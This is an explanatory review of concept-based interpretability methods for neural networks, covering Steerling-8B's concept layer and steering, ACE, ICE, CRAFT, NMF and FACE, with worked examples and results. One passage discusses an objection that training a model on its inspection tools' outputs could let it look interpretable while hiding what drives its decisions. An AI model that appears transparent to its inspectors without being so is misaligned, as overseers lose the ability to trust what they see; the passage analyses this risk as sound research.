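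As computing power increased across a series of smaller models, the concepts' share rose and the named concepts matched their labels better. The series included both diffusion models and ordinary models that predict the next token. From these models, the researchers predicted a share of 91.9% for Steerling, which used about 250 times as much computing power as the largest of them. The actual share was about four percentage points lower. Among the smaller diffusion models, computing power explained only about half of the variation in this share.

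The effect of removing Steerling's residual depends on whether it is removed before or after training. Guide Labs reported in its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), that removing it from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Guide Labs also describes the residual in its code documentation as a "small correction term". But when Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model without a residual, it did much worse from the start. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a text, its accuracy levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the same model with a residual and 25% for guessing.

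One possible explanation is that the residual helps the other layers learn and matters less once they have. The residual was also blanked out at random during training, so Steerling learned to work without it. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version of the design that passed only the two concept sums to the output. Guide Labs gave up that stricter bottleneck to improve accuracy.

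### Steering with named concepts

To steer Steerling towards a concept, Guide Labs adds the concept's vector to the hidden states in several layers before the concept layer. Madsen and colleagues tried this with 72 random concepts. Mistral rated the text from 0 to 2 on how clearly the concept appeared and on how well the text read. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either is low.

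| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| After main training, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After main training, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After mid-training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After the main training run, steering the model toward a concept produced more of that concept than prompting did, but the text was much worse. Steering also failed on many rarer concepts, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. The researchers attribute both problems to the absence of steering during training, so they included it in mid-training, a second run on 150 billion tokens.

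With practice, the model learned to activate the added concept and favour its typical words. In a shorter test run, practice raised the quality rating from 0.99 to 1.14 but the concept rating only from 1.21 to 1.24. Most of the improvement in the concept rating therefore seems to come from other changes in mid-training. Even after mid-training, the combined rating for steering only matched what a prompt had achieved before it.

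The exact split of the score doesn't cover this kind of steering, because the added vector passes through further nonlinear layers. Steering through such layers can have very unintuitive effects. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) found a single vector that steered ordinary language models towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. He did not test Steerling, whose training with named vectors may make it respond more predictably.

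Suppressing a concept can also have side effects. Subtracting the vector for academic and commercial publishing made words like "ISBN" and "Penguin" less likely, as intended, but it made "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely, because the vector itself makes those words less likely. Guide Labs now blocks such increases, but the example shows that a named concept can influence words unrelated to its name.

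### The cost in capability

Steerling averages 51.6% on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Six open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times more computing power, average 57.8%. Their averages range from 48.2% for LLaMA2 7B to 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B.

This comparison shows that a model with a concept layer can be useful, but not how much the layer hurts performance, because the models also differ in their training data and methods. Madsen and colleagues ran a fairer test at smaller sizes by training the same model with and without the layer. They found that the layer caused a small shift in how error falls with computing power, and that the penalty did not grow. However, the concept layer makes up 89% of the parameters in their smallest model and 4% in Steerling, which distorts the trend at the small end. There is no matching 8-billion-parameter model without the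 layer to confirm the trend.

### Exact contributions and incomplete names

Madsen and colleagues distinguish two ways an explanation can be faithful. Causal faithfulness requires that the concepts take part in computing the output, that their stated contributions predict the effects of editing the concepts, and that the edits resemble training conditions. Semantic faithfulness requires that each concept's description is accurate and that the concepts account for enough of the prediction.

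The arithmetic ensures that edits in the concept layer meet the middle causal condition. In the example, setting "criminal trials" to zero and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the score for "guilty" by exactly 3.6. But the arithmetic doesn't establish whether the concept's name is accurate. Suppose the activation leaked the defendant's sex, as "striped" leaked the bird's, and was 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women. The contributions of 3.6 and 2.8 would be exact, but both would be attributed to "criminal trials". Madsen and colleagues give a similar example and class concept leakage as a failure of semantic faithfulness. They discourage it by sometimes feeding the true labels to the output layer during training, but none of their four interpretability metrics is a leakage score like those used for bottleneck models.

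The split also comes late, after 32 layers. When a user asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, Steerling recommended diversifying, and the leading concepts included "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". These are the topics of the answer, and advice to buy the single stock might well have drawn on the same ones. Whatever led the model to recommend diversifying instead happened in the layers before the split. Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim to make the whole model understandable.

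In *simulus shortform*, the LessWrong user simulus raised a more basic objection. Training a model to match concept labels resembles what some safety researchers call "the most forbidden technique", training a model on the output of the tools used to inspect it. The model could then look interpretable even if the named concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

Madsen and colleagues don't discuss this comment, but their design implies an answer. Steerling's concept vectors are terms in the sum that produces the output, so editing one must change the scores, whereas a probe reads a concept without contributing to the output. This answers the objection as simulus put it, but only for edits. In normal use, the three parts add up to *h* again, and the model gives the same answer as if it had skipped the concept layer. The parts would add up to *h* even if the concept vectors were random,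 because the residual would make up the difference.

The better evidence against the objection is therefore that the finished model still does well on several benchmarks without its residual, which would be unlikely with random vectors. That test keeps the 101,196 discovered concepts in place. Removing them too, and counting how many questions the model still answers correctly with only the named concepts, would show how much Steerling depends on its dictionary.

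## ACE: finding concepts by clustering image segments

ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation) looks for concepts in a trained image classifier without a concept dictionary. It cuts the photographs of one class into patches, groups the patches that produce similar activations, and treats each group as a concept. Amirata Ghorbani and three colleagues, including Been Kim, introduced it in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* because TCAV can test only the concepts an analyst thinks of.

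### From 50 police vans to a ranked list

Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to 100 random ImageNet classes, using the classifier Inception V3. For the class "police van", the procedure works like this:

1. **Segment.** Take 50 training photographs of police vans and divide each into patches with SLIC, an algorithm that groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour. Do this three times per photograph, for 15, 50 and 80 patches, to capture objects, parts and textures. This gives about 50 × 145 = 7,250 patches.
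2. **Resize.** Cut out the rectangle around each patch, fill the area outside the patch with grey, and stretch the rectangle to the network's input size.
3. **Record.** Run each patch through the network and save the activations of a late layer.
4. **Cluster.** Sort the activations into 25 groups with k-means. This algorithm assigns each patch to the nearest of 25 centres, moves each centre to the average of its patches, and repeats.
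5. **Filter.** Keep the 40 patches nearest to each centre, and drop clusters that are too small or come from too few photographs.
6. **Rank.** Use each remaining cluster as a set of concept examples for TCAV and sort the clusters by TCAV score.

Asphalt appears in almost every photograph of a police van, so it forms a cluster, but it turned out to be unimportant, while the tyres and the word "Police" ranked high. Patches of grass may also form a cluster even if only one photograph shows grass, and the filter is meant to remove that cluster.

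The filter keeps a cluster if its patches come from more than half of the photographs, if they come from more than a quarter of the photographs and outnumber the photographs, or if there are more than twice as many patches as photographs. For 50 photographs, the last two conditions require more than 50 and more than 100 patches. Trimming leaves at most 40 patches in each cluster, so the counts must refer to the clusters before trimming.

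At most 25 × 40 = 1,000 patches remain, about 14% of the original 7,250. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) lists this loss of information among several concerns about ACE.

### Basketball without the ball

For the basketball class, the most important concept was the players' jerseys, not the ball. The lights mattered more than the seats for carousels. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training photographs from the basketball class and found a jersey in 48. TCAV could have revealed the importance of jerseys only if someone had thought to collect pictures of them.

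A high TCAV score doesn't prove that the network uses a concept, so the researchers also pasted patches from a class's four top-ranked concepts at random positions on a blank image and had the network classify it. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network chose the right class for more than 80% of these images, and for over half of the classes it did so for more than 40%. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time.

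Jerseys were among the patches that seemed to be enough for a correct answer. This is good evidence that the network can recognise basketball from jerseys, though other cues may be available when a photograph shows the ball.

Some results were harder to interpret. For one class, ACE found separate clusters for wavy, calm and shiny ocean, all with similarly high scores. The network may represent these surfaces differently, or ACE may have split one concept into three.

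### How people judged the clusters

Thirty people took an intruder test, where they picked the one image out of six that didn't belong. Of the 30 scored questions, 15 used ACE's clusters and 15 used hand-labelled concepts from Broden. People found the intruder 99% of the time for ACE and 97% for Broden. ACE keeps only the patches nearest to each cluster's centre, which probably explains part of its high score.

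In a second test, 30 people saw four patches from one cluster and four random patches from the same class. They picked the cluster as the more meaningful set 95.6% of the time, then described their choice in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym of it, and 77% used one of the two most common words. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head".

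ACE did much worse in a harder test by Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*. They showed 41 people an image with one region highlighted and asked which of five concepts from the same class the region belonged to. With ACE's concepts, people were right 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and they called only 46% of the concepts recognisable.

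The researchers' own method, HU-MCD, reached 70% and 67%. It uses a modern segmentation model instead of SLIC, but it also changes the clustering and the way patches enter the network, so the better segments may not explain the whole gain. An older method, MCD, which doesn't segment images, did worse than ACE on matching, at 31%.

People can also agree on what a cluster shows when the network's task doesn't depend on it. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) generated images with up to 15 kinds of shape, only five of which determined the labels. Each discovery method had to return five concepts. For each method, eight people looked at ten examples of each concept and named the shape the examples shared.

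| Method | Answers that matched the most common answer (of 5) | Relevant shapes found (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| ACE | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| ACE with patches of fixed shape instead of SLIC segments | 4.63 | 3.00 |
| Plain k-means on such patches | 4.75 | 3.75 |
| Yeh and colleagues' method | 5.00 | 5.00 |

People nearly always agreed on what ACE's clusters showed, but the clusters covered only about half of the relevant shapes. The other clusters presumably showed irrelevant shapes or repeated ones. Yeh and colleagues' method did better partly because it adjusts its concepts until they preserve the network's predictions, whereas ACE never checks whether its concepts do.

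### Adding and deleting concepts

To test the ranking, Ghorbani and colleagues segmented 1,000 new images from the same 100 classes and assigned each segment to the concept with the most similar examples. The network kept about 80% of its original accuracy when given only the segments of the five top-ranked concepts. When they removed those five concepts, it misclassified more than 80% of the images it had classified correctly before.

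This test counts the concepts removed, but removing five large concepts erases more of an image than removing five small ones. Grobrügge and colleagues therefore plotted accuracy against the share of pixels hidden, using 500 images from ten classes. When they started from a hidden image and revealed concepts in ACE's order, the result was close to random. The comparison with HU-MCD is somewhat unfair to ACE, because ACE ranks concepts once per class, while HU-MCD ranks them separately for each image.

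Neither test shows whether all of ACE's concepts together explain the network. Yeh and colleagues measure this with a completeness score:

completeness = (accuracy from the concepts alone − accuracy of guessing) / (network's accuracy − accuracy of guessing)

Suppose a network is 90% accurate, guessing is 10% accurate, and predictions from the concept values alone are 50% accurate. The completeness is (50 − 10) / (90 − 10) = 50%.

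A list can contain nearly every relevant concept and still score zero. For example, if the right answer is "yes" whenever an odd number of shapes is present, and each shape independently appears half of the time, then checking for all but one of the shapes predicts the answer no better than guessing. TCAV may also miss such shapes, because it relies on a concept having a roughly linear effect on the output.

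### The choices that remain

With ACE, nobody has to name concepts in advance or collect examples of them, but people still make several decisions that affect the result.

| Choice | Setting in the 2019 experiments | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Class and photographs | 50 training images per class | Patterns that don't appear in these images can't be found |
| Segmentation | SLIC with 15, 50 and 80 patches | A concept has to fit roughly into a patch |
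| Layer | One late layer, mixed_8 | Earlier layers are better at matching colours and textures, later ones at matching objects |
| Number of clusters | 25 | Too many clusters split concepts, and too few mix them |
| Filter | 40 nearest patches, plus minimum frequencies | Rare or varied concepts may disappear |

In *Validating Automatic Concept-Based Explanations for AI-Based Digital Histopathology*, Sauter, Lodde and colleagues (2022) applied ACE to networks that classify images of skin tissue. They chose the number of clusters by trial and error, lowering it when they saw duplicates and raising it when clusters looked mixed. This is sensible, but an analyst who adjusts the settings until the clusters make sense will tend to find concepts that match human expectations, which is a bias ACE was supposed to reduce.

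Someone also has to interpret the patches, which takes more expertise for skin tissue than for police vans. In Sauter and colleagues' study, two clusters, one for melanoma and one for other skin tumours, contained cell nuclei of similar size, shape and colour, and differed most obviously in the surrounding tissue. The researchers found some of ACE's results unintuitive from a clinical perspective, and the patches were too small for a reliable diagnosis.

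### Grey filling and stretched patches

The network was not trained on grey-filled, stretched patches, so its activations may reflect the fill and stretching as well as the content. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that convolutional networks can give a wrong answer when even a small part of an image is masked, apparently because they respond to the pattern of the mask.

Sauter and colleagues saw this happen with ACE. Their networks treated the outline of the SLIC patches as a sign of cancer, the resulting clusters looked random or meaningless, and some TCAV scores favoured the wrong class. The problem disappeared when they trained the networks on images with random grey areas. But this requires training a new network, so it can't help explain an existing one.

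Stretching removes information about size and proportions. Inception V3 takes images 299 by 299 pixels. With 80 patches per image, an average patch covers about 1,100 pixels, or 33 by 33 if it is square, and ACE enlarges it about ninefold in each direction. With 15 patches, ACE enlarges the average patch about fourfold. A strip 90 pixels wide and 30 high becomes a square, so a round mark on it becomes an oval three times as high as it is wide.

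Ignoring size can be useful, as when ACE grouped two car windows together although one was twice as large as the other. But Sauter and colleagues kept the patches at their original size because cell size matters in tissue images. Activations from convolutional layers then led ACE to group patches by their position in the image, so the researchers had to use later layers instead.

These distortions can also affect the ranking. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023) tested ACE on photographs of concrete in which cracks distinguish the classes. Normal concrete appeared in 80% of ACE's concepts and cracks in 20%. That imbalance is unsurprising if most of the surface is intact, but the cracks should have ranked first. In one of three runs, the top concepts contained no cracks. The paper attributes this to the segmentation, padding and resizing. Its own method, which preserves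 scale, found the cracks in both runs shown.

The supplement to *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025) compares different ways of preparing patches within HU-MCD. Its normal procedure passes a mask through the network along with the image, so that later layers ignore most of the hidden area. Replacing this with grey filling made the concept rankings less faithful to the network. The loss was similar whether the patches kept their original size or were cropped and stretched as in ACE.

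This result surprised the researchers, because a small patch at its original size is surrounded by much more grey. They conclude that distorting a patch's scale and proportions must also do harm, which offsets the benefit of less grey. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't measure the two effects separately.

### Concepts that don't fit in one patch

ACE compares individual patches, so it can't find a concept that no single patch shows. The symmetry of a face, the number of wheels on a van and the position of a ball above a hoop all depend on how several parts of an image relate. Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that ACE covers only concepts that appear as groups of pixels, and that more abstract ones may be hard to extract.

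Location causes a similar problem. Sauter and colleagues considered testing whether ACE could reveal a network's reliance on the centre of the image, but dropped the idea because ACE's cropped patches don't show where in the image they came from.

ACE did find a different planted flaw, a small red square in the upper left corner of every cancer image. The network classified the test images perfectly, and one of the high-scoring clusters consisted of red squares. A list of medical concepts would not have included them. But this was an easy case, since the square had a single colour and fitted into one patch.

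ACE can find a feature that covers the whole image if the feature is visible in each patch. Sauter and colleagues trained another network on melanoma images from one collection and images of other tumours from a second, which had been stained and scanned differently. ACE returned one significant concept, and all its patches came from the same collection. The researchers confirmed this by listing the source of every patch, because it was hard to tell from the patches alone that staining was the common feature.

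A patch can contain more than one concept, but k-means assigns each patch to exactly one cluster. A patch that shows a tyre on asphalt is therefore grouped with tyres, with asphalt, or with other patches that show both. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin et al., 2023) describes k-means as a restricted form of matrix factorization that represents each activation by a single concept. Less restricted forms can represent the same patch as part tyre and part asphalt.

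## Concepts found by matrix factorization: ICE and CRAFT

ICE and CRAFT, two successors of ACE, find concepts in image classifiers using non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). Unlike ACE's clustering, NMF can describe a patch as a mixture of concepts.

### How NMF splits activations into parts

Put the activations of many image patches into a table *A*, with one row per patch and one column per unit. NMF approximates this table by the product of two smaller ones:

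*A* ≈ *UW*

Each row of *W* is the direction of one concept. Each row of *U* belongs to one patch and lists how much of each concept the patch contains. The analyst chooses the number of concepts, often 25, and an algorithm looks for the tables that minimise

½‖*A* − *UW*‖², with no negative entries in *U* or *W*

where ‖*A* − *UW*‖² is the sum of the squared differences between all entries of *A* and *UW*.

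Suppose a layer has three units, the direction for "tyre" is (2, 1, 0) and the direction for "asphalt" is (0, 1, 3). A patch with activations (2, 2, 3) then contains one part tyre and one part asphalt, because the two directions add up to these values.

NMF doesn't allow negative amounts, so nothing can cancel what a concept adds. With negative amounts, the algorithm could describe a patch of bare road as "street scene minus car". In NMF, a direction that includes activity missing from a patch makes the fit worse, so the directions tend to match parts that recur in many patches. Fu, Huang and colleagues (2018) illustrate this in *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* by applying NMF to the pixels of 13,232 photographs of faces, instead of to activations. With 49 directions, NMF split the faces into recognisable parts. They were repeating a well-known 1999 experiment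 by Lee and Seung, whose directions included noses, ears and eyes.

The activations themselves must not be negative either. Layers that end in a ReLU meet this condition.

### Two exact answers for the same table

A perfect fit doesn't guarantee that NMF has found the right concepts. For example, if two units have activations (2, 1) on one patch and (1, 2) on another, at least two factorizations reproduce these activations exactly.

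| Concept directions | Amounts in patch 1 | Amounts in patch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| (2, 1) and (1, 2) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 |

In the first answer, both patches mix the same two concepts, while in the second, each patch is a pure example of its own concept. There are infinitely many other answers, such as the directions (3, 1) and (1, 3). *A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2016) gives a larger example of the same kind and calls such factorizations non-identifiable.

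Fu and colleagues explain the general reason. For any invertible matrix *Q*,

*UW* = (*UQ*)(*Q*⁻¹*W*)

so the new tables *UQ* and *Q*⁻¹*W* fit as well as the old ones. The ban on negative entries rules out many choices of *Q*, but often not all of them. Some of the remaining choices only reorder or rescale the concepts, which is harmless. Others produce different concepts.

Extra assumptions can single out one set of directions. One, separability, requires each concept to have at least one patch that contains nothing else. Researchers who analyse aerial images call this the pure-pixel assumption, because some pixels show only one material. The directions are then among the rows of *A*, and an algorithm only has to find the rows from which it can build all the others. In the example, it would return (2, 1) and (1, 2). *Nonnegative matrix factorizations and related compositional models* (2025)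 names minimum volume as the other main assumption. It favours directions that enclose the data as tightly as possible, which gives the same answer here.

If the network used (1, 0) and (0, 1), both assumptions would give the wrong concepts. Fu and colleagues note that it would be better to state such conditions in terms of the data, where researchers could check them, but that this is generally very hard.

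Fu and colleagues compared two methods for finding topics in 1,683 news articles, one guaranteed to give a unique solution under mild conditions and one with no known guarantee. The first cleanly separated five news stories, including a strike at General Motors and a basketball final, but the second spread words about the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal over several topics.

### ICE: factorization instead of clustering

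In *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2021) replaced ACE's clustering with matrix factorization. Their method, ICE, factorizes the activation maps of a convolutional layer and ranks the resulting directions with TCAV. It is "invertible" because multiplying the factors *U* and *W* gives an approximation of the original activations. An analyst can feed this approximation to the rest of the network and check how closely the output matches the original.

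Zhang and colleagues compared several kinds of factorization in computational tests and experiments with people, and concluded that NMF was best for both fidelity and interpretability.

The CRAFT paper argues that ICE ties concepts to positions, so that grass at the bottom of an image counts as a different concept from grass at the top. This would be true if each direction had separate entries for every position, as a CAV for a flattened layer does. But if each position is its own row of *A*, one direction can represent grass anywhere in the image.

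### CRAFT: from crops to concepts

CRAFT stands for Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization. Fel and colleagues mainly applied it to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

1. **Select.** Collect images that the network assigns to a class, whether or not it is right. Using only correct answers would hide some of the network's biases and failures.
2. **Crop.** Cut out random rectangles and resize them to the network's input size.
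3. **Record.** Average each unit's activation map over all positions, so that each crop gives one row of *A*.
4. **Factorize.** Use NMF to find 25 directions.
5. **Interpret.** Look at the crops with the largest amount of each concept.

For "chain saw", the concepts seemed to be the engine, the blade, a human head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

Cropping avoids the grey filling that ACE puts around its segments. Fel and colleagues argue that modern networks can cope with crops because they are often trained on them. Resizing still removes information about size, as it does in ACE.

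### Splitting a mixed concept

The last layers of a classifier tend to merge everything that belongs to one class, so a direction found there may blend several concepts. CRAFT can split such a blend using an earlier layer. It takes the 10% of crops with the largest amounts of the blended concept, records their activations in the earlier layer and runs NMF on those activations alone. The resulting directions are sub-concepts, which the analyst can split again.

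The analyst decides when a concept is unclear enough to split, which makes the results easier to understand but favours concepts that people already recognise. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts are hard to label and that interpreting them may invite confirmation bias.

CRAFT tested its sub-concepts on 36 people who work in machine learning and 37 who don't. Participants first saw five image crops and tried to pick the one that belonged to a different concept from the same class.

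| Group | Intruder found among concepts | Intruder found among sub-concepts | Preferred the sub-concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 70.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| Others | 61.1% | 67.0% | 75.0% |

Guessing would find the intruder 20% of the time, so both levels were fairly coherent. The improvement from splitting was statistically significant only for the non-experts (*p* = 0.043).

The last column comes from a second task, in which participants saw a crop and chose whether it fitted better with its sub-concept or with the broader concept. This result is less informative because the algorithm had grouped similar crops into each sub-concept, so participants could prefer the sub-concept even if it had no clear meaning.

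### Measuring importance with Sobol indices

CRAFT ranks concepts by how much the network's output varies when their amounts vary. It multiplies the amount of each concept *i* by a random number *M*ᵢ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and runs the rest of the network to get an output *Y*. The total Sobol index of the concept is

*S*ᵢ = E[Var(*Y* | all *M* except *M*ᵢ)] / Var(*Y*)

The numerator is the average variance that remains when all the other random numbers are fixed.

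Suppose *Y* = 3*M*₁ + *M*₂. A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the first concept contributes 9/12 to the variance of *Y* and the second contributes 1/12. Their indices are therefore 0.9 and 0.1. If each concept matters only when the other is present, as in *Y* = *M*₁*M*₂, each index is 4/7, or about 0.57. These indices sum to more than 1 because each includes the interaction between the two concepts.

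Fel and colleagues prefer Sobol indices to TCAV's gradients, which measure only the effect of tiny changes and become noisier the further a layer is from the output. But a Sobol index has no sign. With *Y* = 3*M*₁ − *M*₂, the indices are again 0.9 and 0.1, although the second concept now lowers the output. An analyst who sees only the ranking could mistake evidence against a class for evidence in its favour.

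To compare the two rankings, Fel and colleagues removed concepts in order of importance and recorded how quickly the class score fell. They also started with no concepts and added them back in. On 100,000 ImageNet images, repeated with five random seeds, the score changed faster with the Sobol ranking than with TCAV's in both tests. The same held when they replaced NMF with principal component analysis (PCA) or two other factorizations. These tests suit Sobol indices particularly well, since the indices are also based on reducing the amounts of concepts and watching the output. The results support using the indices to predict the effect of removing a concept, but give little evidence about whether the directions are the right ones.

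### Heatmaps for single concepts

CRAFT also shows where in an image a concept appears. For a new image, it keeps *W* fixed and finds the non-negative amounts of each concept that best reproduce the image's activations. A heatmap requires the gradient of one of these amounts with respect to each pixel, but CRAFT finds the amounts through an iterative search.

Fel and colleagues avoid tracing the gradient through every step. The best solution has to satisfy a set of equations *F* = 0. When the activations change slightly, the solution must change in a way that keeps *F* at zero, and the implicit function theorem gives the size of that change:

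∂(solution)/∂*A* = −(∂*F*/∂solution)⁻¹ ∂*F*/∂*A*

The usual gradient calculation then continues from the activations back to the pixels.

In one example, the network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the moon as "shovel". An ordinary saliency heatmap shows only which region mattered. CRAFT's two leading concepts were dirt and what Fel and colleagues call ski pants. People often wear ski pants when they shovel snow, so the network may have mistaken the astronaut's trousers for them, which would explain the error. The name "ski pants" is an interpretation of a group of image crops, and the direction might equally stand for thick, wrinkled fabric.

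### Can people predict the classifier's answers?

Fel and colleagues tested CRAFT on three tasks from an earlier benchmark. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images together with the network's predictions and explanations, then predicted its answers for seven new images shown without explanations. The utility score is their accuracy divided by that of people who had trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped.

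| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary heatmap for the task | 1.34 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT's concepts without heatmaps | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT's concepts with heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

The husky task tests whether people can detect a bias in the classifier. Their accuracy averaged 94% with CRAFT, compared with 62% without explanations. For leaves, CRAFT was barely better than the best heatmaps. For foxes, where the network makes complex mistakes, people were right 52% of the time with CRAFT and 60% without explanations.

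Only 22 to 32 participants tested each version of CRAFT and ACE on each task, and the other scores seem to come from the earlier benchmark, so small differences mean little. CRAFT improves on ordinary heatmaps most where they already worked. The overall pattern matches the conclusion of *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) that heatmaps helped people find biases in simple cases but were ineffective in complex ones.

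### Clustering, PCA, NMF and autoencoders as one problem

In 2023, Fel and colleagues pointed out that the main discovery methods all solve the same problem, dictionary learning. Each method minimises ‖*A* − *UW*‖² but places different constraints on the tables *U* and *W*.

| Method | Restriction |
|---|---|
| k-means clustering (ACE) | Each patch contains an amount of 1 of a single concept and none of the others |
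| PCA | The directions are perpendicular to each other and have length 1 |
| NMF (ICE and CRAFT) | No amounts or directions have negative entries |
| Sparse autoencoder | A neural network computes the amounts, and only a few per patch may differ from zero |

The methods are closer than they look. If the directions in NMF also have to be perpendicular, the solution is equivalent to k-means.

The restrictions on the factorization determine which concepts a method can find. PCA finds directions along which activations vary, so it may miss a dog's head if every image in the dog class shows one. Its reconstructions can also contain negative activations, which can't occur after a ReLU.

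Fel and colleagues compared PCA, k-means and NMF, but not sparse autoencoders, on three networks. They used the last layer before the output and 10 ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50. Lower values are better, except for the share of zero amounts.

| Measure | PCA | k-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Share of amounts that are zero | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
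| Change in directions between subsets of images | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Difference between real and reconstructed activations as a group | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Distance from a reconstruction to the nearest real activation | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

They conclude that NMF is the best compromise. It reconstructs activations almost as well as PCA, and its directions change much less from one subset to another. However, NMF does not have the best score outright on any measure for this network, and someone who cares most about stable concepts could reasonably choose k-means.

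A concept can help reconstruct the activations without being important to the network's prediction. For example, a "grass" direction may help reconstruct the activations for photographs of St Bernards, even if the network recognises the dogs without it. In the last layer, importance is easy to calculate because the class score is a weighted sum of the activations. Removing a concept lowers the score by the concept's amount times the dot product of its direction and the class's weights. Fel and colleagues prove that ranking concepts by this quantity is optimal for the removal and insertion tests in the last layer.

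The calculation works for single images, so it can help explain individual mistakes. For the class "lemon", peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of the images. The network classified an orange as a lemon because of its peel, and a cathedral roof as a lemon because of its wedge shape. When the most important concept was a pile of round yellow objects, the network was right only 40% of the time.

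### Similar activations, different predictions

NMF gives errors of the same size equal weight in every unit, but later layers may be more sensitive to errors in some units than in others. Suppose a network predicts "train" when 10*a*₁ − *a*₂ is positive and "bus" otherwise, and the original activations are (1, 9).

| Activations | Squared error | 10*a*₁ − *a*₂ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: (1, 9) | 0 | 1 | Train |
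| Reconstruction 1: (0.8, 9) | 0.04 | −1 | Bus |
| Reconstruction 2: (1, 8) | 1 | 2 | Train |

By NMF's objective, the first reconstruction is better because its error is 25 times smaller, even though it changes the prediction. In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) found such changes in practice. They took images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly and replaced the activations with CRAFT's reconstructions. For the class "train", the network then classified only 40% of these images correctly.

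Their method, FACE (Faithful Automatic Concept Extraction), adds a penalty for changed predictions:

½‖*A* − *UW*‖² + *λ* KL(*p* ‖ *q*)

Here *p* is the list of class probabilities that the network computes from the original activations, and *q* is the list it computes from the reconstruction. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), is zero if the two lists are identical and grows as they become more different. The number *λ* is the weight of the penalty.

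A small divergence guarantees similar predictions, because the absolute differences between the probabilities add up to at most √(2 KL). The table gives the ResNet-34 results. The last column measures how much accuracy falls as the most important concepts are removed, and higher is better.

| Images | Method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 |
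| ImageNet | CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 |
| ImageNet | FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | ICE | 0.308 | 0.596 | 0.632 |
| COCO | CRAFT | 0.457 | 0.600 | 0.691 |
| COCO | FACE | 0.462 | 0.458 | 0.894 |
| CelebA (faces) | ICE | 0.148 | 0.212 | 0.365 |
| CelebA | CRAFT | 0.498 | 0.110 | 0.604 |
| CelebA | FACE | 0.375 | 0.021 | 0.635 |

FACE preserved the predictions best on all three image sets, and its reconstructions kept the network's top answer in every class shown. The guarantee is still loose on ImageNet, where a divergence of 0.220 allows the differences to add up to 0.66, so as much as 33 percentage points of probability could move between classes. For CelebA, the limit is about 10 points.

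The CelebA results also suggest that the penalty isn't the only reason for FACE's advantage. CRAFT minimises only the reconstruction error, so with the same activations and number of concepts, its lowest possible error can't be higher than FACE's. Yet its error was 0.498, compared with 0.375 for FACE. NMF algorithms can get stuck in a solution that no small change improves, and FACE may have found a better one because it starts and searches differently. Comparing FACE with the same algorithm at *λ* = 0 would isolate the effect of the penalty.

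The right *λ* depends on the data. On ImageNet and COCO, a value of 0.00001 was enough to improve the removal score, and values above about 1,000 made it much worse. On CelebA, which had only four classes, the score kept improving as *λ* increased to about 100,000.

FACE and CRAFT sometimes rank different concepts first. For people with grey hair, CRAFT's top concept was hair and FACE's was facial features. Bhusal and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies on the face. They didn't test whether people understand FACE's concepts, a limitation they acknowledge.

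The penalty also can't solve the problem of multiple answers, because both terms of FACE's objective depend only on the product *UW*. Two pairs of tables with the same product get the same objective value. In the earlier two-patch example, suppose the class score is the first unit's activation. With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), only the first concept raises the class score, but with (2, 1) and (1, 2), both concepts do. FACE's objective is the same for both answers, although they give different accounts of what the network uses.

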